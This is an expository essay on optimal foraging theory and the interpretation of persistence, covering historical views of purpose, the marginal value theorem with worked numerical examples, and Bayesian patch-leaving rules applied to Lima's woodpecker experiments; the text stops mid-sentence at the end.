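# Optimal foraging, patch leaving and the rational abandonment of goals

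## Persistence as a sign of purpose, and why it can mislead

Optimal foraging theory is a family of models in behavioural ecology, the study of how an animal's behaviour helps it survive and reproduce. Biologists use the models to work out how an animal should spend its time and energy when looking for food, then check the answer against what animals do. Much of the work concerns a recurring choice, which Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025) describe in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* as whether to pursue a resource or abandon it for an alternative.

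Suppose a hungry bird is picking caterpillars off a branch. At first it finds one every few seconds. After a few minutes it has eaten the easy ones and has to turn over leaves to find the rest. It flies to another tree when perhaps a third of the caterpillars are left. An observer who measures motivation by persistence (continued effort despite delay, difficulty or failure) will give this bird a low score, because it was hungry and left food that was within reach.

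A bird's persistence score is a poor guide to what it wants. A bird that leaves a tree after eating the easy caterpillars scores low, but it can find more easy ones in the next tree, a short flight away. Another bird, just as hungry, might strip every branch before moving on. It would score higher for persistence but eat less by the end of the day. That score would reflect less efficient foraging, with no sign that the bird wants food more.

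Ecologists call the branch a patch, meaning a bounded source of reward that an agent can exploit and then leave. A bush can be a patch, and so can a problem in an exam. The time the bird spends on the branch is its residence time, and the unrewarded time between leaving one patch and starting on the next is its travel time. The bird's rate of gain is the food it gets per minute, which drops as the branch empties. Its average rate is the food it gets per minute over the whole outing, including flights. If the branch now gives two caterpillars a minute and the bird averages four over a morning, the bird gains two caterpillars by staying another minute but forgoes about four. The food it forgoes elsewhere is its opportunity cost. The marginal value theorem, the best-known result in the field, uses this comparison to give an exact rule for when to leave. A bird is over-staying if it remains longer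 than is optimal under such a model.

### How persistence became a mark of purpose

People treated persistence as a sign of purpose before foraging theory existed, and it was a sensible way for an onlooker to judge whether something was acting toward an end. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog swims back down and around the rim. James described the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he made the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, his criterion for the presence of mind.

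The filings in James's examples persist the longest, because they never stop pushing. Romeo gives up on the wall almost at once. The frog gives up on swimming upwards, and would suffocate if it kept butting the glass. In these cases, the sign of purpose is partly a readiness to quit what isn't working.

James reports an argument from Pflüger and Lewes that sets a stricter standard for purpose. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere mechanism would not do this, any more than the right trigger of a shotgun fires the left barrel. On their account, failure keeps the animal in a state of disappointment, and it tries new things until one succeeds. James declined to say whether they had reasoned well. By their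 standard, a purposive creature must not only change its methods but also keep trying until it gets what it was after.

The British psychologist William McDougall made persistence part of his definition of behaviour. In *Psychology*, McDougall (1912) contrasts a billiard ball, which stays put until something pushes it, with a guinea-pig taken from its hole and set down on the grass. The guinea-pig runs for its hole and tries to get round or over any obstacle, persisting "until it achieves its end or until its energy is exhausted". He finds the same marks of behaviour in worms and starfish, which keep striving and try different movements when the first ones fail, although nothing outside them has changed.

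McDougall's guinea-pig stops only when it succeeds or collapses, never because the hole is no longer worth the trouble. Most of his other cases follow the same pattern. The nesting bird redoubles her efforts when something obstructs her, and the caged migratory bird beats against the bars until she escapes or is worn out. One exception is a man who loves his native country but takes a job abroad because he has to earn a living. For years he does that job faithfully while he saves for the journey home. McDougall writes that the man's dominant purpose is to return, yet an observer who measured his progress towards home on an ordinary working day would record none.

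The American psychologist Edward Tolman, who became known for his experiments with rats in mazes, wanted to make purpose something an experimenter could study. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), he took what he called an objective, external standpoint and set out to examine how purpose works, leaving aside how it feels. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credits him with being the first to recognise that the study of animal behaviour requires purpose and knowledge to be open to experiment. According to a review of Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), purpose consists in persistence and docility, where docility means teachableness. The reviewer adds that experiments can show both in the single-celled *Paramecium*. Persistence is much easier to measure, because it takes a stopwatch or a count of attempts, whereas docility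 takes repeated trials and some evidence that the animal has learned from them.

An obvious objection at the time was that the test counted too many things as purposeful. Clark Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quotes an analogy by the psychologist Albert P. Weiss, which assumes that every raindrop somehow gets to the ocean. One drop may land on a leaf, fall to another leaf, reach the ground and run on above or below the surface. The drops reach the same end by different routes, but "purpose" here can mean only that practically every drop arrives.

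McDougall's condition that outside circumstances stay unchanged partly answers this objection. The drop changes direction only where the ground makes it, whereas a starfish lying on its back tries one arm after another against the same patch of sea floor. A machine whose internal state changed after each failure could do that too, so this mark can't establish that anything is conscious or alive. It can be evidence of goal-directedness in a weaker sense, the degree to which an agent's behaviour is organised around bringing about a particular outcome. That is the sense an experimenter needs for most purposes.

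Raindrops can lead an observer to see a goal where there is none, while the bird on the branch can lead an observer to miss a real one. A test that accepts only success or exhaustion as proper endings invites the second mistake. It leaves out valuation, which McDougall's later chapter on purposive psychology, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, describes as an activity that an agent applies to a possibility it foresees, and that inclines the agent to seek or accept that possibility, or to avoid or reject it. An agent that can weigh an outcome in this way can also conclude that it is not worth pursuing.

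### Giving up a patch, a method or a goal

An agent that "gave up" may have withdrawn effort from a patch, a method, or the goal itself. Psychologists call such withdrawal disengagement, and much confusion comes from not saying what the agent disengaged from.

A bird leaves a patch when it flies from one tree to another. It is seeking food before and after the flight, and it leaves the first tree as part of that search.

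Romeo drops a method when he meets the wall, and Tolman's rats did the same in the laboratory. When experimenters blocked a path that the rats had learned, the animals found other ways to the goal box. Carroll recounts in *Purpose and Cognition* that Tolman eventually proposed that the rats had learned a cognitive map of their surroundings, rather than a discrete set of responses, as other accounts held. An observer who scored persistence on the original path would rate a rat with such a map poorly, but would give a high score to a rat that could only repeat its trained turns and so kept running into the barrier.

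Giving up the goal is harder to interpret, because the agent does stop working towards the outcome. Even so, it may have wanted the outcome and may still want it. A climber who turns back two hundred metres below a summit because a storm is coming has abandoned the goal of reaching the top that day. This does not show that she never cared about it. She judged that the summit was not worth a serious risk of death, and she would have gone on in clear weather. Other climbers turn back because they have lost interest, and an observer who sees only the descent cannot tell which reason applies.

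Which kind of giving up has occurred depends on how the observer describes the goal. A bird that flies off has abandoned its goal if that goal was "the caterpillars on this branch", but only a patch if the goal was "food for today". Patches can also be hard to define because, as Grima and colleagues point out, real landscapes rarely divide into neat patches of consistent size. Some researchers therefore define patches by the animal's own movements, looking for the places where it switches from wide search to close search.

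This flexibility can be abused, because someone could redescribe any failure as loyalty to a higher goal. They could say, for example, that a student who drops every course he starts is pursuing "a life that suits him". Such a claim is empty unless someone specifies the goal beforehand and says what behaviour would count against it.

### What fixes a decision to leave

The best time for an agent to leave depends on the value of the outcome, the remaining yield, the time, energy and risk involved in continuing, the alternatives, and the agent's beliefs about all of these.

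How long a bird stays on a branch may reflect its hunger very little when its only alternative is to feed on another branch. This is a problem for observers who score persistence, since they usually hope to measure how much the agent wants the outcome. Suppose hunger doubles the value of every caterpillar, both on this branch and on the next tree. If only food and time matter, the comparison between staying and leaving is unchanged, so a starving bird should leave at the same moment as a slightly hungry one. Hunger makes a difference when the bird has to weigh food against something else, such as safety or rest. A starving bird should keep feeding under a circling hawk for longer than a well-fed one.

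The remaining yield is how much food the patch can still provide, and how quickly. A bird may be right to leave a branch that holds plenty of food if the food takes too long to extract, so leaving food behind is weak evidence that the bird was indifferent to it.

Continuing also uses energy, causes wear and exposes the animal to danger, especially from predators. Grima and colleagues cite evidence that risky surroundings affect animals' decisions to forage even after researchers account for nutritional state. So an animal that leaves good food in an exposed place may be as hungry as one that stays to eat in cover.

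How long an animal should stay also depends on its alternatives, because staying has an opportunity cost. It makes sense for a bird to leave a tree earlier when other rich trees are close by than when the next one is a long flight away. The alternative can also be something other than food. A parent bird may do better to go back and guard its nest than to find another caterpillar anywhere. The same bird on the same branch, equally hungry, can therefore have good reason to leave after two minutes one day and after five the next, because of something that happened half a kilometre away.

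How long an agent persists also depends on its beliefs. The bird can't count the caterpillars on the branch or on the next tree, so it has to judge from what it has seen and caught so far. If the best ones are hidden on the undersides of leaves, it may leave a rich branch after a run of bad luck, and an observer who knows where they are will think it foolish or half-hearted. Leaving may still have been right, given what the bird knew. Beliefs can also keep an agent in place. Food in nature tends to come in clumps, so finding some is a reason to expect more nearby. Grima and colleagues note that behaviour that looks irrational in a laboratory often makes sense given how uneven and clumped real environments are.

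The bird can do all this without reasoning, by following a leaving rule that uses its experience in the patch to decide whether to stay or go. The rule can be as crude as "leave after twenty seconds without a find". Grima and colleagues stress that biologists developed the classical models to explain why evolution would favour a behaviour, not how a brain produces it. When we call a bird's departure rational, we mean that its rule suits its circumstances. We usually mean more than that when we call a person's decision rational, because people can give reasons, and sometimes give bad ones.

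An agent that stops early may care little about the outcome. It may also have met falling returns, rising costs or a better option, or have drawn a reasonable conclusion from poor information. A single measurement of persistence cannot distinguish these five explanations. Whether the subject is a rat in a maze, a person who drops out of a degree or a language model that abandons a task, the difficulty is finding observations that distinguish an agent that stopped for good reasons from one that never had the goal.

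An observer can't tell an animal's purpose from a single departure. A bird feeding on a branch and a bird sheltering there from the rain may both fly off after three minutes and leave the same caterpillars behind. But the feeding bird should leave sooner if there are fewer caterpillars or a richer tree nearby, while the sheltering bird will leave when the rain stops.

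## Theory: leaving a source whose returns fall predictably

The decision to leave is easiest for a bird that already knows how much food the branch holds, how fast its catch will fall off as it feeds, and how long the flight to the next tree takes. Such a bird could choose its departure time before it landed, because it would learn nothing new by feeding there. The American ecologist Eric Charnov solved this version of the problem in 1976 with the marginal value theorem. The same mathematics shows when hunger should change how long the bird stays.

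In *Optimal Foraging*, Charnov and Orians (2006) trace the work to a lecture on the subject that Gordon Orians gave to an ecology class in the winter of 1971. They describe the lecture as disorganized and poorly conceived. The two of them then formed a small seminar with two other people, and the group produced the basic models over two academic quarters. Charnov did most of the mathematics, and Orians supplied more of the biology.

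### Charnov's problem and its solution

Suppose a bird spends its life flying from tree to tree. All the trees are alike, and each is untouched when the bird arrives. The flight between them always takes T minutes. If the bird stays t minutes on a tree it collects an amount of food g(t), which ecologists call the gain function. One full cycle of flying and feeding takes t + T minutes and brings in g(t), so the bird's average rate is

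R(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

The bird controls only t, not the trees or the distances between them. The problem is to find the t that maximizes R(t).

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, lists the model's assumptions. The forager maximizes its long-term average rate of net energy intake. It meets patches one after another and can't search for the next while feeding. The gain function starts at zero and rises at first, but its slope eventually decreases, so each extra minute brings in less than the one before. The forager knows all of this in advance and learns nothing useful from what it catches.

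Suppose a bird that spends time t on each tree stays one moment longer on each. During that moment it collects food at its current rate, which is the slope of the gain function, g′(t). If this rate is above the bird's average, the extra moment raises the average, just as an exam mark above a student's average raises it; if the rate is below the average, the extra moment lowers it. So the bird should stay until the two rates are equal.

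Calculus gives the same answer and shows that there is only one such point. Differentiating R(t) by the quotient rule gives

R′(t) = [g′(t)(t + T) − g(t)] / (t + T)²

The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator decides whether a longer stay helps. Call the numerator D(t). At the moment of arrival g(0) is zero and D(0) = g′(0)T, which is positive, so a bird that has just landed gains by staying. The slope of D(t) is g″(t)(t + T), because the two terms in g′(t) cancel. That slope is negative as long as returns are diminishing. D(t) therefore falls steadily, and if the tree holds a finite amount of food it must cross zero exactly once. The average rate rises until the crossing and falls afterwards. Setting D(t) to zero gives the marginal value theorem:

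g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

The left side of the equation is the rate at which the bird is gaining food at the moment it leaves, and the right side is its average rate over feeding and flying together. That average depends partly on the bird's choice of t, so the equation determines both the best length of stay and the best achievable average.

People often solve the problem with a graph instead. The horizontal axis shows time since the bird arrived at the tree, and the vertical axis shows the food it has gained. The gain curve rises steeply from zero and then flattens. The bird left the previous tree T minutes before it arrived, so its departure is marked on the horizontal axis T minutes to the left of zero. A straight line from that mark to the curve at time t covers t + T minutes horizontally and g(t) units of food vertically, so its slope is the average rate of a bird that leaves at t. The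 steepest line from the mark that still meets the curve just touches it, and the point of contact gives the best time to leave. The line and the curve have the same slope at that point, as the theorem requires.

Biologists have applied the theorem well beyond feeding. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) lists applications including how long male insects should copulate, how many eggs an animal should lay in a clutch, and when a virus should burst the bacterium it has infected. A virus has no appetite, so if its timing fits the theorem, natural selection is enough to explain the fit. A well-timed departure therefore doesn't show that a forager wanted the food.

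### A worked example

Let each tree hold 100 units of food, and let the bird find food at a rate proportional to what remains. It starts at 10 units a minute and slows down from there. With time in minutes, the gain function is

g(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10))

and its slope is g′(t) = 10e^(−t/10). Putting both into the theorem and rearranging gives

e^(t/10) = 1 + (t + T)/10

The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but trial and error on a calculator soon gives a value for t. If the flight takes 5 minutes, the two sides are equal at t ≈ 8.6. By then the bird has eaten 57.6 units and leaves 42% of the food behind. Its current rate has fallen to 4.24 units a minute, which equals its average over the 13.6 minutes of flying and feeding.

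| Travel time (minutes) | Best stay (minutes) | Food left uneaten | Average rate (units per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 66% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 42% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 22% | 2.2 |

The bird and the tree are the same in every row. The bird should eat only a third of the food on each tree in a dense wood, but more than three quarters where trees are 20 minutes apart. This difference comes from the distance between trees, so how thoroughly the bird clears each tree is not a reliable measure of its hunger.

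The theorem's best-known prediction is that a forager should stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. In the drawing, a longer flight moves the left end of the line further left, so the line touches the curve later. The drawing works only if all patches are alike and travel uses only time. Calcagno and colleagues proved that the prediction also holds when patches differ and when travel uses energy as well as time, which researchers had doubted. Stephens reports that nearly every experiment on the question has found the effect, and cites an argument by John McNamara that any model of a rate-maximizing forager would predict it. The effect is therefore good evidence that an animal trades food against time, but weak evidence that it follows Charnov's model in particular.

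Small errors in departure time have little effect on a bird's average rate. With a 5-minute flight, a bird that stays 7 or 10 minutes instead of the optimal 8.6 loses only about 1% of its average rate, and one that stays 12 minutes loses about 3%. Larger errors matter more. A bird that always leaves after 3 minutes loses about 24%, and one that always stays 20 minutes loses about 18%. There is therefore little pressure on a bird to time its departure to the minute, and an observer should not infer much from a one-minute error.

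### What happens when the agent wants the food more

Hunger, in this model, changes what a unit of food is worth. Let k stand for that value, so that a stay of t minutes is worth kg(t). A starving bird might have a k of 2 where a comfortable one has a k of 1. The average rate of gain in value is then

kg(t) / (t + T)

Doubling k doubles this quantity for every possible stay, so the best stay remains the same and the condition for leaving does not depend on k. In the example, the bird should leave after 8.6 minutes whether it values food highly or only slightly.

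Calcagno and colleagues proved this result for any gain function in a habitat of identical patches with fixed travel time. They also showed that it holds in a mixed habitat if the gains in every kind of patch grow by the same factor. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* likewise shows that the optimal stay is independent of the initial rate of reward when patches decline exponentially, as in the example here.

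Time is rarely the only cost, though. Suppose that each minute in a patch also costs the bird s, and each minute of travel costs it c. The question is then whether a higher k can change the stay. The answer takes a few lines of algebra and does not rest on a published result. The net average rate is

[kg(t) − st − cT] / (t + T)

Differentiating as before, the numerator of the slope is

(kg′(t) − s)(t + T) − (kg(t) − st − cT)

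When we multiply this out, the terms in st cancel and leave −sT + cT. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the new condition for leaving:

k[g′(t)(t + T) − g(t)] = (s − c)T

The expression in square brackets is D(t) from the original derivation, and it falls as t increases. We can write the condition as D(t) = (s − c)T/k and see what happens as k grows.

If staying costs more per minute than travelling, the right-hand side is positive. A higher k lowers it towards zero, so D(t) has to be smaller and the bird stays longer. If travelling costs more, the right-hand side is negative. A higher k raises it towards zero, so D(t) has to be larger and the bird leaves sooner. If the costs are equal, the right-hand side is always zero, so k doesn't affect how long the bird stays.

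With a 5-minute flight and the same trees as before, the best stays in minutes are:

| Value of food (k) | Staying costs more (s − c = 2) | Equal costs (s − c = 0) | Travelling costs more (s − c = −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

We can check an entry without calculus by computing the net rate directly. With k = 1, s = 2 and c = 0, a bird that stays 6 minutes nets 3.01 units a minute, one that stays 6.9 minutes nets 3.03, and one that stays 8 minutes nets 3.01.

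This pattern arises because a cost that the bird bears every minute, wherever it is, lowers its net rate by the same amount however long it stays, and so gives it no reason to change its stay. Only the difference between s and c matters. The bird spends a smaller share of its time on whichever activity, feeding or flying, has the higher cost per minute. As the food becomes more valuable, this difference has less effect and the stay moves back towards 8.6 minutes, but never past it. As hunger increases, it is therefore sensible for a bird on a tiring perch to become more persistent and for a bird that dreads the flight to become less so.

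Hunger changes how long the bird stays only if the bird is trading food against something that hunger does not make more valuable, such as comfort or avoiding injury. If s and c are energy that the bird burns, hunger makes that energy more valuable too, so all three terms grow by the same factor and k cancels out again.

Motivation can also decide whether the bird forages at all. Suppose that every minute of foraging, on the tree or in the air, subtracts 5 from the bird's gain, while resting leaves it unchanged. With k = 1, the bird's best net rate is 4.24 − 5 = −0.76 a minute, so it should rest. With k = 2, its best net rate is 8.48 − 5 = 3.48 a minute, so it should forage. Once out, it should still leave each tree after 8.6 minutes, so an observer who timed only the visits to trees would miss the effect of hunger.

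### When only one patch gets better

The invariance result applies to an agent that values food more wherever it finds it. If only one tree improves, the bird should stay there longer, because its alternatives have not changed. Suppose one tree holds food worth twice the usual amount, and such trees are so rare that the bird's average rate stays at 4.24. The bird should leave when its current rate in value, 2g′(t), has fallen to 4.24, which takes about 15.5 minutes. If the food in every tree doubled in value, the bird should still leave after 8.6 minutes.

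If an experimenter enriches one patch and the animal stays there longer, the animal has responded to the value of that patch relative to the others. Its general appetite for food may not have changed, so the longer stay does not show that it was more motivated.

If better trees are common, they also change how long the bird should stay on ordinary ones. Suppose half the trees hold 100 units and half hold 200, in random order, still 5 minutes apart. The bird's best average rises from 4.24 to about 6.7 units a minute, and it should leave any tree when its current rate there falls to that average. This happens when about 67 units remain, after about 11 minutes on a rich tree and 4.1 on an ordinary one. The bird used to stay 8.6 minutes on an ordinary tree, and those trees are as good as they were before. If the rich trees held at least a little over three times as much as the ordinary ones,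 the bird should leave an ordinary tree as soon as it landed.

Calcagno and colleagues proved more generally that improving one kind of patch always shortens the best stay in every other kind that the forager still uses. If the improvement multiplies the gains, it also lengthens the best stay in the improved patches. They also found that when patches differ by such a multiple, the average stay is shorter than if all the patches were the same. This is consistent with the example, where the average stay over both kinds of tree is about 7.5 minutes.

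Whether a forager should stay longer in a better patch than in a poorer one in the same habitat depends on what makes the patch better. Many researchers have tested the prediction that it should always stay longer, and have attributed that prediction to the theorem. Suppose that in the wood where trees are 20 minutes apart and the bird spends 15.1 minutes on each, it comes across a rare tree with the usual 100 units of food, all of it twice as easy to find. It should leave that tree after about 11 minutes, having eaten 89% of the food instead of the usual 78%. Calcagno and colleagues showed that, for curves of this shape, a forager should leave faster patches sooner once it is taking more than about 63% of the food they hold.

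A richer environment can therefore lengthen an animal's stay in a patch, shorten it or leave it unchanged. Interpreting an animal's departure requires knowing which patches improved and whether they gained more food or food that was easier to get.

### Assumptions that often fail

The derivation assumes an endless day, so every minute the bird saves on one tree can be used on another. This assumption fails near dusk. Suppose a bird reaches a fresh tree 14 minutes before dark, and the next tree is 5 minutes away. If it left after 8.6 minutes, the leaving time given by the theorem, it would have only 24 seconds to feed on the second tree and would eat about 62 units in total. If it stayed until dark, it would eat about 75. Someone who applied the theorem to this last visit would wrongly conclude that the bird had over-stayed by more than 5 minutes. The same goes for any agent with a deadline,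 such as a student on the last question of an exam.

Long-term average rate may also be the wrong thing to maximize. In their review *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) already expected the simple models to need much modification where the currency was more complicated than energy. Stephens gives two reasons why rate fails as a currency even when only food and time matter, one of which is variability. If two food sources both average 10 joules a minute, one steadily and the other in rare windfalls, a rate-maximizer would be indifferent between them, but real animals are not. Yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred the certain option when they were getting enough food to maintain their weight, and the variable option when they were not. A bird that would starve on the average return has good reason to gamble, so hunger changes behaviour here even though the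 average rates are equal.

Delay poses a similar problem for the theory. In experiments Stephens describes, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and the experimenter fixes the total length of each cycle so that taking the small reward saves no time. A rate-maximizer would always wait, but the animals prefer the immediate reward. If that preference carries over to patches, a forager might stay for the last few bites on a branch because the food on the next tree is five minutes away, even though leaving would bring in more food over the day.

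Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, points out that foraging animals may also be watching for predators or looking for mates, and that they differ in hunger and energy reserves. He simulated foragers in a habitat of rich, medium and poor patches, and calculated what each should do given its current reserves and the dangers it faced. The best policies consistently involved longer stays than the theorem predicts. Real animals also tend to stay longer than it predicts, so at least some apparent over-staying may be a fault in the model rather than a mistake by the animal.

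Another simplification is that food arrives smoothly. The curve g(t) has a slope at every instant, but caterpillars come one at a time, and between catches a bird's rate of gain is zero. The smooth curve is best read as an average over many visits to similar trees. Stephens calls the theorem an abstract mathematical condition, distinct from the rule of measuring the current rate and leaving when it equals the average. A good rule will satisfy the condition, but the theorem doesn't specify how the animal does so. In the example, a bird could satisfy it either by always leaving after 8.6 minutes or by always leaving after eating 58 units, without measuring a rate or knowing its average.

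How an observer divides up the landscape also matters, since each patch needs its own gain function. In *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, Dunning remarks that bumblebee studies often support the models when researchers count a single flower as the patch, but rarely do when they work at the next scale up, within a cluster of flowers. This is his personal observation, but it suggests that a poor fit may come from the observer's choice of unit as well as from the bee's behavior.

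Real foragers most plainly violate the assumption that they know the gain function in advance. Charnov's bird leaves because the branch is getting worse, and it always knew when that would happen. Stephens credits Allan Oaten (1977) with a different economic reason to leave, that a forager can learn by feeding in a patch that the patch was poor from the start. A real bird that has caught nothing for a minute may have emptied the branch, or may have had bad luck on a full one. It should leave in the first case and stay in the second, but it has to choose without knowing which is true.

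## Theory: leaving when the remaining yield is unknown

When Charnov published the marginal value theorem, he claimed that it would be easy to extend to foragers that find food by chance, but he didn't explain how. Oaten responded in *Optimal foraging in patches* (1977) with a model in which the forager finds prey one at a time, at moments it can't predict, and patches that look alike hold different numbers of prey.

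Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, sets out what Oaten's forager does know. It knows how common rich and poor patches are, how captures tend to be spaced in a patch with a given number of prey, and how long it takes to reach the next patch. It uses this knowledge and its catch so far to decide when to leave. Any leaving rule then has a long-run average rate of

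R = E[G] / (E[S] + T)

where E[G] is the average number of prey the forager catches per patch, E[S] is its average stay, and T is the travel time. The formula is Charnov's with averages in place of a fixed curve, but the forager is choosing something different. Charnov's bird chooses a time to leave. Oaten's bird chooses a rule that covers every possible run of luck, so it may leave two identical trees at different times because it was luckier on one of them.

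### The rule for staying

Let C be the highest average rate that any leaving rule can achieve. A bird that leaves can expect to earn C from then on, so it should stay only if it can do better than C for the rest of its visit. Green's condition for staying is that the bird has some way of continuing for which

(expected further gain) / (expected further time in the patch) > C

The flight to the next tree doesn't enter the comparison, because the bird will have to make it whenever it leaves.

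In McNamara (1982), *Optimal patch use in a stochastic environment*, the same condition appears as a difference. McNamara's potential function is the largest value, over all ways of continuing, of

(expected further gain) − C × (expected further time in the patch)

The subtracted term is the food the bird gives up by staying, so the potential is the advantage of staying over leaving, measured in food. The bird should stay while the potential is positive. Green finds McNamara's theorem hard to apply to particular cases and thinks it is most useful for proving that a rule found by other means is the best one.

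A simpler rule is to leave when the expected rate of finding food in the next moment falls to C. Green notes that this rule generally isn't optimal, though several theorists have assumed it was. A bird that searches a little longer also gains information, which can be worth more than the food it finds. An experiment with woodpeckers shows how large the difference can be.

### Lima's woodpeckers

In Lima (1984), *Downy Woodpecker Foraging Behavior*, free-roaming woodpeckers searched small, thin logs with holes drilled in them. The logs all looked the same, but only some held food. In the version that Green analysed, each log had 24 holes. Sixty percent of the logs were empty, and the rest had bits of sunflower seed in exactly 12 holes. Green measured time in holes searched and assumed a travel time of four holes between logs, which seemed close to the real figure.

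A bird that searched every hole of every log would collect an average of 4.8 seeds per log in 28 units of time, a rate of 0.1714. The best possible rule achieves a rate of 0.3028. However, the first hole of a fresh log has only a 20% chance of holding a seed, so a bird that left whenever the chance for the next hole was below 0.3028 would leave every log without searching it and find no seeds.

The table shows the situation of a bird that has found only empty holes so far. The figures follow from the numbers of logs, holes and seeds. The last column assumes that the bird leaves if the first three holes are empty but searches the whole log if it finds a seed in one of them. In the bottom row, the bird tries a fourth hole before giving up.

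| Empty holes so far | Chance the log holds food | Chance of a seed in the next hole | Expected seeds per hole if it continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 25% | 13% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 14% | 7.5% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 7% | 4% | 0.26 |

After two empty holes, the bird has only a 7.5% chance of finding a seed in the third. It should still look, because finding one would mean that another 11 are in the remaining holes. In McNamara's terms, continuing is worth about 0.12 of a seed more than leaving. After three empty holes, continuing is worth about 0.07 of a seed less than leaving, so the bird should leave.

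Green works backwards from the last hole to find the best rule for every situation. Let t be the number of holes the bird has searched, x the number of seeds it has found, and r the chance that the next hole holds a seed. If the bird has found any seeds, it knows that the log started with 12, so r = (12 − x)/(24 − t). If it has found none, r comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The same theorem gives the chances in the table.

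The calculation starts with a guess for C. Suppose the bird searches one more hole and then does whatever is best. Its expected further seeds, g, and expected further holes, s, are

g(t, x) = r[1 + G(t + 1, x + 1)] + (1 − r)G(t + 1, x)

s(t, x) = 1 + rS(t + 1, x + 1) + (1 − r)S(t + 1, x)

Here G and S are the seeds and holes that the bird can expect from its next position. The calculation runs backwards, so it has already covered that position. If g/s is greater than C, the bird should stay, and g and s become the values of G and S for its present position. Otherwise it should leave, and both values are zero.

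Suppose a bird has searched 22 holes and found 11 seeds, and one seed is left in one of the two remaining holes. The bird is certain to find it if it keeps searching, so g is 1. It will need to search one more hole half the time and two the other half, so s is 1.5. The ratio g/s is 0.67, and the bird should stay.

When the calculation reaches the start of the visit, G(0, 0)/[S(0, 0) + T] is the average rate that the resulting rule achieves. Green then adjusts the guess until this rate equals C. For the woodpeckers, the two are equal at 0.3028, with an average of 4.24 seeds and 10 holes per log. The method works only if the time spent and the number of finds contain all the useful information about what remains, so that the exact timing of earlier finds doesn't matter. This condition holds here because the seeds are placed at random and the birds search the holes systematically.

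Under the best rule, the bird leaves if the first three holes are empty or if it finds many seeds very quickly, for example nine in the first ten holes. Only three seeds are then left among the other 14 holes. Even if the bird left as soon as it found the last seed, it would expect to search about 11 more holes. That is 0.27 seeds per hole, which is less than it can average elsewhere.

### Judging a forager by the rate it achieves

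A real woodpecker may not be able to count to 12, so Green also considered a simpler rule. The bird leaves if the first k holes are empty, and otherwise searches the whole log. With k = 3, the bird wrongly abandons 11% of the logs with food, because their first three holes are all empty. Its average gain is 0.4 × 0.89 × 12, or about 4.28 seeds, and its average stay is 10.5 holes. Adding four for travel gives a rate of 0.2953. The same arithmetic gives the rates for other values of k.

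| Rule | Seeds per unit of time | Share of the best rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search every hole | 0.1714 | 57% |
| Leave after 1 empty hole at the start | 0.2500 | 83% |
| Leave after 2 | 0.2877 | 95% |
| Leave after 3 | 0.2953 | 98% |
| Leave after 4 | 0.2929 | 97% |
| Leave after 6 | 0.2780 | 92% |
| The birds' own mixture | 0.2859 | 94% |
| Best possible rule | 0.3028 | 100% |

Lima's model predicted that the birds would always give up after the same number of empty holes. The number varied, although the most common one matched the prediction in two of the three environments Lima set up. Lima described the agreement as qualitative but not quantitative, and suggested that the birds might be poor at counting, might be checking whether the environment had changed, or might behave somewhat at random.

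Green found that this variability reduced the birds' foraging rate very little. A bird that gives up after two holes or four does almost as well as one that gives up after three. Averaging the rates for each value of k over the birds' actual departures gives 0.2859, more than 94% of the best rate. Green concludes that we should judge foraging behaviour by the rate it achieves rather than by how closely it resembles the optimal rule.

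The rate of 0.2859 was calculated from when the birds left, not measured from how much they ate. It is also an average of rates, which differs slightly from total seeds divided by total time when a bird mixes its rules. Neither point changes the conclusion. A more serious limitation is that every value of k from two to six earns more than 90% of the best rate, so a high rate can't identify the rule a bird is using. Comparing the birds with a sensible baseline is more informative. Searching every hole earns 57% of the best rate, and the birds achieved about 87% of the possible improvement over that.

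A bird that followed the best rule perfectly would still abandon about one in nine of the logs that held food without eating anything from them, and it would search three holes in every empty log. In *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020) found more generally that when an ideal forager is very uncertain about how much food a patch holds, it tends to stay longer in poor patches and leave rich ones sooner than it would if it knew which were which.

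### Whether a find should lengthen or shorten the stay

Biologists were comparing simple leaving rules before Oaten's model appeared. In a 1974 experiment with black-capped chickadees, Krebs, Ryan and Charnov considered three. Under a fixed-number rule, the bird leaves after catching a set number of prey. Under a fixed-time rule, it leaves after a set time in the patch. Under a giving-up-time rule, it leaves when a set time has passed since its last catch. Krebs and colleagues treated the giving-up-time rule as optimal and thought their data fitted it.

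Iwasa, Higashi and Yamamura showed in 1981 that any of the three rules can be best, depending on how prey are spread among patches. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* (Green, 1989) summarises their results for a forager that searches at random within each patch. If every patch holds the same number of prey, the fixed-number rule is best. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, as they do when prey are scattered independently over the landscape, the fixed-time rule is best. If prey are strongly clumped, so that many patches hold little and a few hold a lot, the giving-up-time rule beats the other two, although a more complicated rule does better still.

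The reason is that each find has two effects. It leaves one fewer prey in the patch, which is a reason to go, and it is evidence that the patch was rich to begin with, which is a reason to stay. Consider three woods in which the average tree holds ten caterpillars, and a bird that catches one the moment it lands:

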